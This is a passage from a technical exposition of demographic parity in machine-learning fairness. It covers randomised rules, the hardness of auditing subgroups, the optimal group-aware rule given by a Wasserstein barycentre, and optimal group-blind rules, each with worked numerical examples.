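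Because of sampling error, a rule that satisfies demographic parity exactly in the population will usually show a small gap between groups in the training data. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) therefore allow the rule to break each constraint slightly on the training data. Sampling error also means that a rule with no gap in the sample will usually have a small one in the population.

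More data would shrink these gaps, but it would not help if the population changed. Suppose a bank replaces the four types with two labels, one for types A and C and one for types B and D, and gives its branches only the labels. In the population just described, half of each group has each label, so every rule that a branch could build on the labels satisfies parity. In another city, group 1 might consist of 35 per cent each of types A and C and 15 per cent each of types B and D, while group 2 is the same as before. There, 70 per cent of group 1 and 50 per cent of group 2 have the first label, so a branch that accepts everyone with that label violates parity. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that, in general, a representation designed to guarantee parity can't keep that guarantee once the distribution of features shifts.

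Changes in outcome rates can have the same effect. Consider a lender whose customers repay at rates of 60 per cent in group 1 and 30 per cent in group 2. In group 1 it approves 70 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. In group 2 it approves 85 and 35 per cent. The overall approval rate is 50 per cent in both groups:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.5.

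If the repayment rate in group 2 now rises to 40 per cent and the lender treats good and bad borrowers as before, the approval rate in group 2 becomes 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55, and parity fails because group 2 has become more creditworthy.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives the exact condition for parity to survive such a change. Let Δₛ be the approval rate among repayers in group s minus the approval rate among defaulters. If parity held before, it holds afterwards only if

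(change in p₁) × Δ₁ = (change in p₂) × Δ₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the repayment rates. In the example both Δs are 0.5, so parity would have survived if the repayment rates in both groups had risen by the same 10 points. If only one group's rate changes, parity survives only when the lender's decisions in that group carry no information about repayment.

### What randomised rules repair

A randomised rule assigns to each feature combination x a probability π(v | x) of predicting v. Suppose the designer fixes a finite list of possible predictions in advance. The counting test then becomes

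Σₓ π(v | x) d(x) = 0 for every prediction v on the list.

The differences d(x) are fixed numbers, so this is a linear equation in the probabilities. The expected squared error is also linear in them, because it is the sum of μ(x) π(v | x)(v − η(x))² over all types and predictions. Minimising the error under these constraints is therefore a linear program, a convex problem for which fast methods exist. Chzhen and colleagues base their method for group-blind regression on this observation.

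Suppose an employer tosses a coin to choose between rules f and g. It then always accepts type A, never accepts type B, and accepts types C and D with probability ½. These four numbers, (1, 0, ½, ½), violated parity as scores in the earlier counterexample, but they satisfy it as acceptance probabilities. The employer accepts 35 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 50 per cent of group 1 and 15 + 17.5 + 17.5 = 50 per cent of group 2. The final decision does not reveal whether f and g agreed.

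Randomisation also reduces the instability, because a small change in the population then requires only a small change in the rule. With group 1's shares at 36, 34, 15 and 15 per cent, the designer can predict 65 for types A and C, 45 for type B, and, for type D, 65 with probability 5 per cent and 45 otherwise. Exactly 51.75 per cent of each group then receives 65. The extra error is about 440, compared with 531 for the best constant prediction.

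Randomising can also make group-aware rules more accurate under parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two equally large groups. Everyone in group 1 has the same recorded features, and three quarters of them have a positive outcome. Half of group 2 also have those features, and half of these people have a positive outcome. The rest of group 2 have different features and never have a positive outcome. A deterministic rule has to accept all of group 1 or none of it, so parity forces it to do the same with group 2, and it is wrong about half of all people either way. A randomised rule can accept each member of group 1 with probability ½ and, in group 2, accept exactly those who share group 1's features. It then accepts half of each group and is wrong about three eighths of all people. Without a fairness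 constraint, randomising could not have improved on the best deterministic rule.

The same linearity holds when chance selects a whole rule, as with the coin toss between f and g. Agarwal and colleagues use this in their work on regression. The expected error of such a mixture is the weighted average of its members' errors, and the same is true of its parity violation at any threshold. Violations of opposite sign can cancel, so a mixture of unfair rules can be fair. The number of constraints also stays manageable when the outputs are classes instead of numbers. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) writes parity as two inequalities for each combination of group and class, or 16 for two groups and four classes.

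In the Gaussian example, however, a finite mixture of affine rules satisfies demographic parity only if every rule in it is constant. The component with the largest variance determines how quickly the probability of extreme scores falls, and that variance is always twice as large in group 2. Randomisation also doesn't remove the dependence on an unknown population, since the differences d(x) still have to be estimated from data.

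Agarwal and Deshpande mention that a randomized rule may give the same person different decisions on different occasions. It may also give two applicants with identical files different results, and a rejected applicant might reasonably object that a coin toss was the only reason for the rejection.

For scores there is a loss of accuracy too. The expected squared distance from the best prediction η(x) is

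(average prediction − η(x))² + variance of the prediction.

If an applicant's best prediction is 55, predicting 45 or 65 with equal probability adds an extra error of 100, while predicting 55 adds none. But replacing each random prediction with its average can break parity, as happens when (1, 0, ½, ½) become scores.

A finer list of possible predictions allows greater accuracy but adds constraints to the linear program, which Chzhen and colleagues warn can become too large to solve in practice.

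### Many overlapping groups

As the example of younger women and older men showed, a rule can satisfy parity for sex and age separately and still violate it for combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem fairness gerrymandering. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a court case where it came up, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, and the judge was concerned about how many protected classes might follow.

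That number grows quickly. Twenty yes/no attributes produce more than a million full combinations, and about 3.5 billion groups if a group's definition may leave some attributes out. But no useful rule can satisfy parity for every conceivable subset of people. The people whom a rule rejects are themselves a subset, with an acceptance rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore require approximate parity for a chosen collection G of groups that have simple definitions in terms of protected attributes:

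P(g) × |P(accept) − P(accept | g)| ≤ γ for every group g in G,

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. The factor P(g) is there because nobody can estimate acceptance rates reliably in tiny groups. It also weakens the protection of those groups. If the overall acceptance rate is 50 per cent, a rule can reject every member of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population and still satisfy the condition with γ = 0.01, since 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

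The main obstacle is searching for a group that the rule treats differently, rather than collecting enough data. According to Kearns and colleagues, the sample needed to estimate the acceptance rates of all combinations of d attributes to a given precision grows only in proportion to d.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a known learning problem. Suppose a rule accepts half of all applicants, and a group g with a share α of the population has an acceptance rate of ½ + β. Someone who predicts "accepted" for members of g and "rejected" for everyone else will be right with probability

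½ + 2αβ.

Suppose a rule accepts half the population, and a group g makes up 20 per cent of the population and has an acceptance rate of 70 per cent. Predicting that the rule accepts members of g and rejects everyone else is then right 58 per cent of the time, so membership of a group with an unusual acceptance rate predicts the rule's decisions better than guessing. Conversely, if membership of some group in G predicts the decisions better than guessing, either that group or its complement has an unusual acceptance rate. Auditing is therefore as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a predictor in a given class that beats guessing, even if no predictor in the class is perfect.

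Computer scientists already knew that weak agnostic learning is hard for some very simple classes. Kearns and colleagues therefore concluded that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can audit every population in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even when groups are defined by a list of required attributes, or by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

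The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary data may be easier. On the Communities and Crime dataset, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as a fast substitute for the hard learning step. They trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. The experiment shows that such heuristics can find and correct many disparities, but they can also miss a mistreated group. Hsu and colleagues point out that the linear-regression approach offers no guarantee even in principle.

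Hsu and colleagues asked whether a guarantee is possible when the attributes are independent and follow standard normal distributions. They considered groups defined by a weighted sum of the attributes exceeding a threshold. When the threshold is zero, so that every group contains half the population, they found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance. For arbitrary thresholds, they showed that even detecting whether a mistreated group exists, without identifying it, is computationally hard. Their proof assumes that learning with errors is hard. This is a problem from cryptography in which one must tell a hidden linear pattern with added noise from pure noise.

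*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the hardness result to groups with a threshold of zero. Under a similar assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a group whose size-weighted gap is within 1/(log d)^(½ + c) of the largest one, where d is the number of attributes and c is any positive number. This is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works for a tolerance that stays fixed as d grows, because the new bound concerns a tolerance that slowly shrinks. So even when the attributes are normally distributed, an auditor can search efficiently for large disparities but has no efficient method that is sure to find small ones.

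## Rules that satisfy parity when they may use the group

A rule that takes the group as an input avoids most of these difficulties. Its designer can choose the predictions for each group separately, as long as they have the same distribution in every group. We can therefore describe every such rule that satisfies parity, and there is an explicit formula for the most accurate one.

### The whole family

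Two choices determine such a rule:

1. a target distribution ν for the predictions,
2. for each group s, a function f(·, s) that carries the group's features to the target, so that f(·, s)♯μₛ = ν.

Any rule of this kind satisfies parity, because its predictions have the distribution ν in every group. Conversely, any group-aware rule that satisfies parity is of this kind, because its predictions have the same distribution in every group, and that distribution is its target.

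The functions for different groups do not have to resemble each other. Suppose an employer measures each applicant's typing speed and reaction time so precisely that nobody ties. It could score each member of group 1 by their percentile for typing speed within group 1, and each member of group 2 by their percentile for reaction time within group 2. The scores are uniform on 0 to 100 in both groups, so parity holds, although they measure different things in each group.

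The extra freedom also helps designers who want a simple formula. In the Gaussian example of Chzhen and Schreuder, where the features have covariance I in group 1 and 2I in group 2, every group-blind affine rule that satisfies parity is constant. With separate weights and constants for each group, parity requires only

β₁·m₁ + b₁ = β₂·m₂ + b₂ and ‖β₁‖ = √2 ‖β₂‖.

The first equation makes the two groups' average scores equal, and the second makes their spreads equal. Because the scores are normal, their distributions are then identical. The designer can choose any weights for group 2, choose any weights for group 1 that satisfy the second equation, and then adjust one of the constants to satisfy the first.

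### When ties get in the way

A deterministic rule gives the same prediction to everyone in a group who has the same features, so it cannot produce every target distribution when some feature combination has positive probability. In the four-type example, 40 per cent of group 1 are of type A and must all get the same prediction, so the group's predictions cannot be uniform on 0 to 100. If no feature combination has positive probability in a group, then for any target distribution there is a function of the features that produces it in that group.

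Randomised rules remove the obstacle because they can produce any distribution on the real line, as Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) point out in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. Divol and Gaucher describe the difference using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. A transport map sends all the probability at one place to a single destination, and a suitable map may not exist. A randomised rule works like a transport plan, which can divide that probability among several destinations, and an optimal plan always exists.

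### The distance between two distributions

To find the most accurate rule in this family, one needs to know how much squared error it takes to turn one distribution of scores into another. The squared Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q is

W₂²(P, Q) = the smallest possible E(A − B)²,

where A has distribution P, B has distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two. This version averages squared distances, whereas the version in the discussion of individual fairness averaged the distances themselves.

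On the real line, the cheapest pairing matches people by rank. To see why, take two starting scores a < b and two destinations c < d. Sending a to d and b to c costs more than sending a to c and b to d, and the difference is

(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(b − a)(d − c).

This is positive, so uncrossing any crossed pair lowers the total. For example, moving scores of 30 and 90 to 35 and 75 costs 25 + 225 = 250 if the lower score goes to the lower destination, and 5,050 if they cross. Once no pairs cross, the person at rank u in P goes to the score at rank u in Q. The distance is therefore an average over ranks:

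W₂²(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ (Q_P(u) − Q_Q(u))² du,

where Q_P and Q_Q are the quantile functions. In the four-type example, the two groups' best predictions are at a squared distance of 620. Conventions vary slightly. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, includes a factor of ½ in the definition, which would make this distance 310.

### Deriving the most accurate rule

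In 2020, Le Gouic and his co-authors found the most accurate group-aware rule that satisfies parity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues found it independently the same year, in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. The result follows from the rank formula in three steps.

Let η(x, s) = E(Y | X = x, S = s) be the best unconstrained prediction, let Fₛ and Qₛ be its cumulative distribution function and quantile function in group s, and let νₛ be the distribution they describe. Let pₛ be the group's share of the population. Take any rule f that satisfies parity, and call the common distribution of its predictions ν. The rule's extra squared error is

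Σₛ pₛ E((η(X, S) − f(X, S))² | S = s).

The first step is a lower bound. Within group s, the rule moves people from their scores under η to their scores under f, so it turns νₛ into ν. It cannot do this more cheaply than the cheapest pairing, and the extra error is therefore at least

Σₛ pₛ W₂²(νₛ, ν) = ∫₀¹ Σₛ pₛ (Qₛ(u) − Q(u))² du,

where Q is the quantile function of ν.

Next, choose the target that makes this bound as small as possible. At each rank u there is one number Qₛ(u) for each group, and Q(u) should have the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. The weighted average is that number, for the same reason that an average outcome is the best prediction under squared error:

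Q̄(u) = Σₛ pₛ Qₛ(u).

No Qₛ decreases as the rank rises, so Q̄ does not either, and it is therefore a quantile function. The distribution with quantile function Q̄ is the barycentre of the groups' distributions.

It remains to find a rule that reaches the bound. If η(X, S) has no atoms in any group, the ranks Fₛ(η(X, s)) spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each group. Feeding these ranks into Q̄ gives predictions that follow the barycentre in every group, and it pairs old scores with new ones by rank, which is the cheapest way. The most accurate rule is therefore

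f\*(x, s) = Σₛ′ pₛ′ Qₛ′(Fₛ(η(x, s))).

The rule takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighted by group size. Requiring parity raises the minimum mean squared error by the weighted sum of squared W₂ distances from the groups' distributions to the barycentre. With two groups, this equals p₁p₂W₂²(ν₁, ν₂).

The 2020 papers assumed that the best predictions have a density in each group. *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) states the result under the weaker assumption that they have no atoms and finite variance. The formula uses the true η and the true distributions, which must be estimated in practice.

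Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. If η is a candidate's current market salary, the rule matches the candidate with a counterpart at the same rank in the other group and assigns both the same weighted average of their two market salaries.

### Normal scores

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed best predictions, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 1, and a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 2. A person z standard deviations above their group's mean has a best prediction of 50 + 10z in group 1 or 40 + 5z in group 2. Averaging the two gives 45 + 7.5z, so the target distribution is normal with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 7.5.

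| Rank in group | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Prediction under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 16% | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 84% | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 97.7% | 70 | 50 | 60 |

At each rank, the rule moves both groups' scores by half the gap between them, which is 5 + 2.5z. Parity therefore requires an average squared change of 5² + 2.5² = 31.25. The two terms correspond to the decomposition of Tierny and colleagues, in which 25 comes from the difference in means and 6.25 from the difference in standard deviations. Equalizing only the averages would require an average squared change of 25, because the employer could subtract 5 from every score in group 1 and add 5 to every score in group 2.

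The choice of functions matters as much as the choice of target. Parity would still hold if the employer kept the same target and reversed the order of group 2, but the extra error would rise from 31.25 to 106.25. Predicting 45 for everyone would add only 87.5.

The correction raises group 2's average by 5 points, but it lowers the scores of members who start below 30, about 2.3 per cent of the group. This is because a member of group 2 with such a score ranks lower in their group than a member of group 1 with the same score does in theirs. For example, a member of group 2 with a score of 25 receives 22.5.

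### Which group moves

The formula weights each group by its share of the population because everyone's error counts equally. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's predictions therefore change more. If group 1 made up 90 per cent of applicants, the target distribution would have a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 9.5, close to group 1's own distribution, and parity would increase the mean squared error by 11.25.

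Chzhen and Schreuder point out that a designer can choose other weights. Equal weights move each group's predictions halfway towards the other's, and weights in inverse proportion to group size move mainly the majority's. With a 90 per cent majority, the extra error, averaged over everyone, would rise to 31.25 with equal weights and 91.25 with inverse weights. The resulting rules differ in how much they change each group's predictions, but they all satisfy parity, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

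If the predictions are salaries, the weights also affect the budget. Weights equal to the population shares keep the overall average prediction the same. Consider ten employees at the median of their groups, nine from the majority with market salaries of 50 and one from the minority with a market salary of 40. With these weights, each would receive 49, and the total would stay at 490. With equal weights, each would receive 45, and the total would fall to 450. Each majority employee would then lose 5, while the minority employee would gain 5.

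### The four types, with randomised ties

In the four-type example, all the best predictions are atoms, and the formula for f\* does not apply directly. The employer can still average the two quantile functions rank by rank:

| Ranks | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Common prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 30 (type D) | 30 (type D) | 30 |
| 10–30% | 40 (type C) | 30 (type D) | 35 |
| 30–40% | 60 (type B) | 30 (type D) | 45 |
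| 40–60% | 60 (type B) | 40 (type C) | 50 |
| 60–70% | 90 (type A) | 40 (type C) | 65 |
| 70–90% | 90 (type A) | 60 (type B) | 75 |
| 90–100% | 90 (type A) | 90 (type A) | 90 |

For each type A applicant in group 1, the employer draws a rank between 60 and 100 per cent at random, so the applicant receives 65 with probability ¼, 75 with probability ½ and 90 with probability ¼. Type B applicants in group 1 receive 45 with probability ⅓ and 50 otherwise. In group 2, type D applicants receive 30, 35 or 45 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and type C applicants receive 50 with probability ⅔ and 65 otherwise. The remaining applicants need no draw, because all the ranks of their type have the same common prediction.

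Both groups move by half the gap in each row, so the cost of parity is

0.2 × 5² + 0.1 × 15² + 0.2 × 10² + 0.1 × 25² + 0.2 × 15² = 155.

Le Gouic and colleagues show that a randomised rule of this kind is the most accurate one whenever some individual score has positive probability. A designer can get nearly the same result by adding a tiny random amount to every score before ranking. Chzhen and colleagues use this method in their algorithm and suggest adding at most about 0.00001. If the employer's files contained a continuous feature, such as the exact time of application, the employer could use it to break ties instead of breaking them at random.

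Without any tie-breaking, parity costs much more here. The most accurate deterministic group-aware rule has an extra error of 338.75:

| Prediction | Types in group 1 | Types in group 2 | Share of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.25 | A | A and C | 40% |
| 50 | C | B | 20% |
| 41.25 | B and D | D | 40% |

This is still better than the 500 of the most accurate deterministic group-blind rule. But it gives type C a higher prediction than type B in both groups, although type B applicants do better on the later assessment. The employer had to combine types whose shares happened to add up, regardless of their scores.

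### Order within groups

The randomised rule does not have this defect. A rule preserves order if, within each group, a person with a higher best unconstrained prediction never receives a lower final prediction than someone with a lower one, that is, if η(x, s) ≤ η(x′, s) implies f(x, s) ≤ f(x′, s). The optimal rule f\* preserves order because it applies Fₛ and then Q̄, neither of which ever decreases. When ties are randomised, chance orders people with equal scores but never puts a lower type above a higher one. In group 2, for example, type D applicants receive at most 45 and type C applicants at least 50.

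The property concerns only order, so distances between people can change. In the normal example, a 10-point difference between two members of group 2 grows to 15 points, while the same difference in group 1 shrinks to 7.5. The correction can therefore magnify small differences within one group, including those due only to measurement error.

### Linear models remain linear within each group

In the normal example, the rule is 45 + 0.75(η − 50) for group 1 and 45 + 1.5(η − 40) for group 2. If η is an affine function of the features, so is the corrected prediction in each group. For linear models whose features are normally distributed within each group, Tierny and colleagues write the optimal rule as

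f\*(x, s) = a + (σ̄ / σₛ) β·(x − mₛ),

where mₛ contains the group's average features, σₛ is the standard deviation of its scores, a is the overall average score, and σ̄ is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations. The rule standardises each score within its group and then rescales it with common values.

The rule multiplies all the weights in a group by the same factor, so the relative importance of the features within the group stays the same. Suppose the two groups in the Gaussian example with covariances I and 2I are equally large, and the best prediction uses the same weights β for both. The factor is then about 1.21 in group 1 and 0.85 in group 2. An analyst can therefore correct an existing linear model without retraining it and still explain each prediction as a weighted sum.

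This requires the groups' score distributions to differ only in location and spread. If scores were normal in one group and uniform in the other, the correction would be a curve.

### From fair scores to fair decisions

Many organisations want a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Without a fairness constraint, a lender makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone whose probability of repaying is at least one half. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove that a lender that must approve every group at the same rate makes the fewest mistakes by computing the optimal fair score f\* and approving everyone for whom it is at least one half. They assume that the repayment probabilities in each group have a continuous distribution with no gaps.

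To see why, suppose the lender approves a share r of each group. Approving someone with repayment probability η instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1. The lender should therefore approve the top share r of each group, and its total gain is

Σₛ pₛ ∫ (2Qₛ(u) − 1) du = ∫ (2Q̄(u) − 1) du,

where both integrals run over ranks from 1 − r to 1. Adding a rank to the approved range increases the gain as long as Q̄(u) exceeds one half. The lender should stop where Q̄(u) equals one half, and Q̄(u) is the fair score of everyone at rank u.

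Suppose repayment probabilities are uniform between 0.4 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.6 in group 2, and the groups are equally large. Without a constraint, the lender approves 83 per cent of group 1 and 17 per cent of group 2, and 28.3 per cent of its decisions are wrong. The fair scores are uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 in both groups, so with a threshold of one half the lender approves the top 50 per cent of each. This is equivalent to requiring a repayment probability of 0.7 from group 1 and 0.3 from group 2, and it raises the error rate to 35 per cent.

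The optimal decisions come from a score whose whole distribution is the same in both groups, so requiring parity at every threshold instead of just one does not make the decisions any less accurate. The lender can also keep the same score if its goal changes, because Gaucher and her co-authors extend the theorem to other performance measures, each with its own threshold. One is the F₁ score, which is higher when a lender approves more of the people who would repay and fewer others. In this example, the threshold that maximises F₁ is about 0.345, at which the lender approves about 76 per cent of each group.

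### Equal features, different scores

One objection to these rules is that they treat people with the same features differently. In the normal example, two applicants can have the same features and a best prediction of 50, but the one from group 1 receives 45 and the one from group 2 receives 60. In hiring, US law prohibits such adjustments to employment test scores by race or sex.

The reply is that people at the same rank in their groups should receive the same prediction. Chzhen and colleagues make this argument in terms of salaries. A score of 50 is the median in group 1 but is higher than about 98 per cent of the scores in group 2. The rule also keeps everyone's rank within their own group.

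How convincing this is depends on why the groups' scores differ. If discrimination has lowered every salary in group 2 without changing their order, a candidate's rank within their group is a better measure of ability than their salary, and two candidates from different groups with the same salary are not equally able. But if discrimination has hurt some members of group 2 more than others, their ranks are distorted too, and the rule preserves that distortion.

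The reply is weakest when the scores are accurate. In the four-type example, type A applicants from both groups do equally well on the later assessment. Yet those from group 2 always receive 90, while three quarters of those from group 1 receive 65 or 75. Keeping the order within each group doesn't justify this difference. An employer who uses the rule in this case needs another justification, such as that opportunities should be shared equally between the groups.

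## Rules that satisfy parity without seeing the group

A group-blind rule has to give the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Chzhen and Schreuder describe two cases in which this restriction does not reduce accuracy. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, every group-blind rule satisfies parity, including the best unconstrained prediction. If no feature combination occurs in both groups, the group can be determined from the features. The designer can then use one formula for group 1's combinations and another for group 2's, which is equivalent to a group-aware rule. Most real data fall between these cases, because the features carry some information about the group but do not fully determine it.

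### Only the difference between the groups matters

Chzhen and Schreuder start by subtracting one group's feature distribution from the other's. Where a feature combination is more common in group 1, the surplus goes into a positive part, μ⁺. Where it is more common in group 2, the surplus goes into a negative part, μ⁻. This gives

μ₁ − μ₂ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

In the four-type example, μ⁺ puts 30 percentage points on type A and 10 on type B, and μ⁻ puts 10 on type C and 30 on type D. The two parts always have the same total, here 40 points, because each group's shares add up to 100 per cent.

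Their lemma is that a group-blind rule f satisfies parity exactly when f♯μ⁺ = f♯μ⁻. To prove it, take any set B of predictions and apply the subtraction to the features that f sends into B:

P(f(X) ∈ B | S = 1) − P(f(X) ∈ B | S = 2) = μ⁺({x : f(x) ∈ B}) − μ⁻({x : f(x) ∈ B}).

Parity means that the left side is zero for every B, and equal pushforwards mean the same for the right side. The counting test for finitely many types is a special case. The proof does not work for group-aware rules, because the features that lead to a prediction in B can differ between groups.

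Features that are equally common in both groups appear in neither part. The predictions for these features don't affect parity, so the most accurate rule uses the best unconstrained prediction, η(x), for them.

### A family of fair rules

The lemma turns one function with an awkward constraint into two functions that the designer can choose separately. Call the features in μ⁺ the group 1 side and those in μ⁻ the group 2 side. The construction has three steps:

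1. Rescale μ⁺ and μ⁻ so that each has a total of 1.
2. Give each person a rank from 0 to 1 according to their best unconstrained prediction, compared only with the rescaled distribution on their own side. Write F₊ and F₋ for the functions that do this.
3. Turn the ranks into predictions with a single continuous, non-decreasing function Q.

The rule is then

f(x) = Q(F₊(η(x))) on the group 1 side, Q(F₋(η(x))) on the group 2 side, and η(x) elsewhere.

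If η(X) has no atoms under μ⁺ or μ⁻, its ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under both. Applying Q to the ranks therefore gives the same distribution under both, so the rule satisfies parity by the lemma. This holds for every choice of Q, so the family of such rules is large.

One member of the family also makes the groups' errors equal. Let Q be the average of the two sides' quantile functions, so that each prediction lies halfway between the scores found at that rank on the two sides. The difference between the groups' mean squared distances from η is

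∫ (η − f)² dμ⁺ − ∫ (η − f)² dμ⁻.

At each rank, both sides are equally far from the midpoint, so the two integrals cancel.

A test scored from 0 to 100 shows what this rule does to individuals. Suppose the best prediction for each applicant is their score, all scores are equally common overall, and t per cent of the applicants with score t belong to group 1. The groups are equally large. Scores above 50 form the group 1 side and scores below 50 the group 2 side. The ranks are ((t − 50)/50)² above 50 and 1 − ((50 − t)/50)² below it, and the rule with equal errors gives these predictions:

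| Score | Probability of group 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 45 |
| 20 | 20% | 55 |
| 49 | 49% | 74.5 |
| 51 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 80 | 80% | 45 |
| 90 | 90% | 55 |

The rule satisfies parity exactly, and both groups have the same mean squared distance from the best prediction. But it gives an applicant who scores 20 a higher prediction than one who scores 80. The prediction falls by 49 points between scores of 49 and 51, because the rule treats someone who scores 49 as a strong member of group 2 and someone who scores 51 as a weak member of group 1, although their scores are almost no evidence of which group they belong to.

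The rule is inaccurate as well. Its extra mean squared error is about 1,042, whereas predicting 50 for everyone would add 833. No fair group-blind rule does better than the constant here. Parity makes f(X) uncorrelated with group membership, and so with the probability of group 1 given the features. In this example η is exactly 100 times that probability, so f is uncorrelated with η too, and

E(η(X) − f(X))² = Var(η(X)) + Var(f(X)) + (E η(X) − E f(X))².

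The first term alone is 833. If the rule could use the group, the loss from requiring parity would be only about 297. A group-blind rule can be useful only if the features carry some information about the outcome that is not also information about the group.

### Any number of groups

With three or more groups, there is no single difference to split into two parts, but fair rules still exist if every combination of features has probability zero in every group. This follows from a theorem Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940.

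With K groups, each set A of feature combinations has a list of K numbers, (μ₁(A), …, μ_K(A)), giving the share of each group whose features lie in A. By Lyapunov's theorem, the collection of all such lists is convex when the groups' feature distributions have no atoms. The empty set has the list (0, …, 0) and the set of all feature combinations has the list (1, …, 1), so for any t between 0 and 1, some set A has the list (t, …, t). A rule that accepts exactly the people whose features lie in A accepts a share t of every group.

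Repeating the argument produces scores that satisfy parity. The first round splits the feature space into two sets that each contain half of every group, and each later round halves every set in the same way. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ sets, each containing 1/2ᵏ of every group. Numbering the sets in order and dividing each number by 2ᵏ gives a score whose distribution in every group approaches the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 as k grows. Applying the quantile function of any target distribution to the limiting score gives that distribution in every group.

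The argument shows that fair rules exist, but not that they are useful, since the cells might depend on something as trivial as the exact second an application arrived. A standard extension of the theorem shows that for any randomised rule with a finite list of predictions, there is a deterministic rule with the same distribution of predictions in every group and the same mean squared error. The deterministic rule replaces randomness with some fine detail of the features, which may seem just as arbitrary to a rejected applicant.

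For group-blind regression, Chzhen and colleagues give a formula for a nearly optimal randomised rule that works with any finite number of groups. The probability of each prediction depends on a person's features only through η(x) and the person's probability of belonging to each group.

### The four types, solved

The four types are atoms, so neither the family nor Lyapunov's theorem applies directly, but with only four types we can find the best rule by hand. As the counting test showed, types A and D must share a prediction, and so must B and C. Each type makes up a quarter of applicants, so the most accurate shared predictions are the averages, (90 + 30)/2 = 60 for A and D, and (60 + 40)/2 = 50 for B and C.

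The extra mean squared error is (30² + 10² + 10² + 30²)/4 = 500. The best constant prediction has an extra error of 525, so the rule makes very little use of what the employer knows about applicants. The extra error was 155 when the rule could use the group and break ties at random.

Type D applicants now rank above type B applicants, although the best prediction is 30 for type D and 60 for type B. The change also lowers the prediction for type A applicants in group 2, the strongest members of the group that parity is meant to help, from 90 to 60. The best group-aware rule leaves them at 90.

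### The most accurate group-blind rule

Chzhen and Schreuder left open whether some fair group-blind rule could be more accurate than every member of their family. Divol and Gaucher answered this in 2024 by describing the most accurate rule for two groups. It depends on how strongly the features indicate the group, which they measure, up to a constant factor, by

Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | X = x)/p₂.

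This equals the difference between the groups' shares of x, divided by the share of x in the whole population. For types A, B, C and D it is 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2.

The lemma makes parity a matching problem, in which each unit of surplus on the group 1 side has to receive the same prediction as a unit on the group 2 side. Giving a unit of surplus at x the prediction v costs

(η(x) − v)² / |Δ(x)|.

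The division by |Δ(x)| is needed because errors count across all applicants, while parity depends only on the surplus. Types A and B each make up 25 per cent of applicants, but A has a surplus of 30 points and B only 10. Changing type B's prediction therefore affects three times as many people per point of surplus as changing type A's.

When a unit at x is matched with a unit at x′, the cheapest common prediction is

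v = (|Δ(x′)| η(x) + |Δ(x)| η(x′)) / (|Δ(x)| + |Δ(x′)|),

and the match costs (η(x) − η(x′))² / (|Δ(x)| + |Δ(x′)|). The prediction moves further for the person whose features reveal more about the group. If the best predictions are 80 and 40, and the first person's features are three times as revealing, both receive 50, so one moves by 30 and the other by 10.

In the four-type example, matching A with D has a cost of 0.3 × 60²/2.4 = 450 and matching B with C has a cost of 0.1 × 20²/0.8 = 50, for a total of 500 again. Matching by rank would pair type B with some of type D, and some of type A with type C, at a total cost of at least 512.5. The minimum over all rules, including randomised ones, is 500, so randomising does not lower the cost here, unlike in the group-aware case.

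This also answers the open question. With ties broken at random, the best member of Chzhen and Schreuder's family has a loss of about 522 in this example, and the member that equalises the groups' errors has a loss of about 583. Both members match people by η alone, regardless of how revealing the features are.

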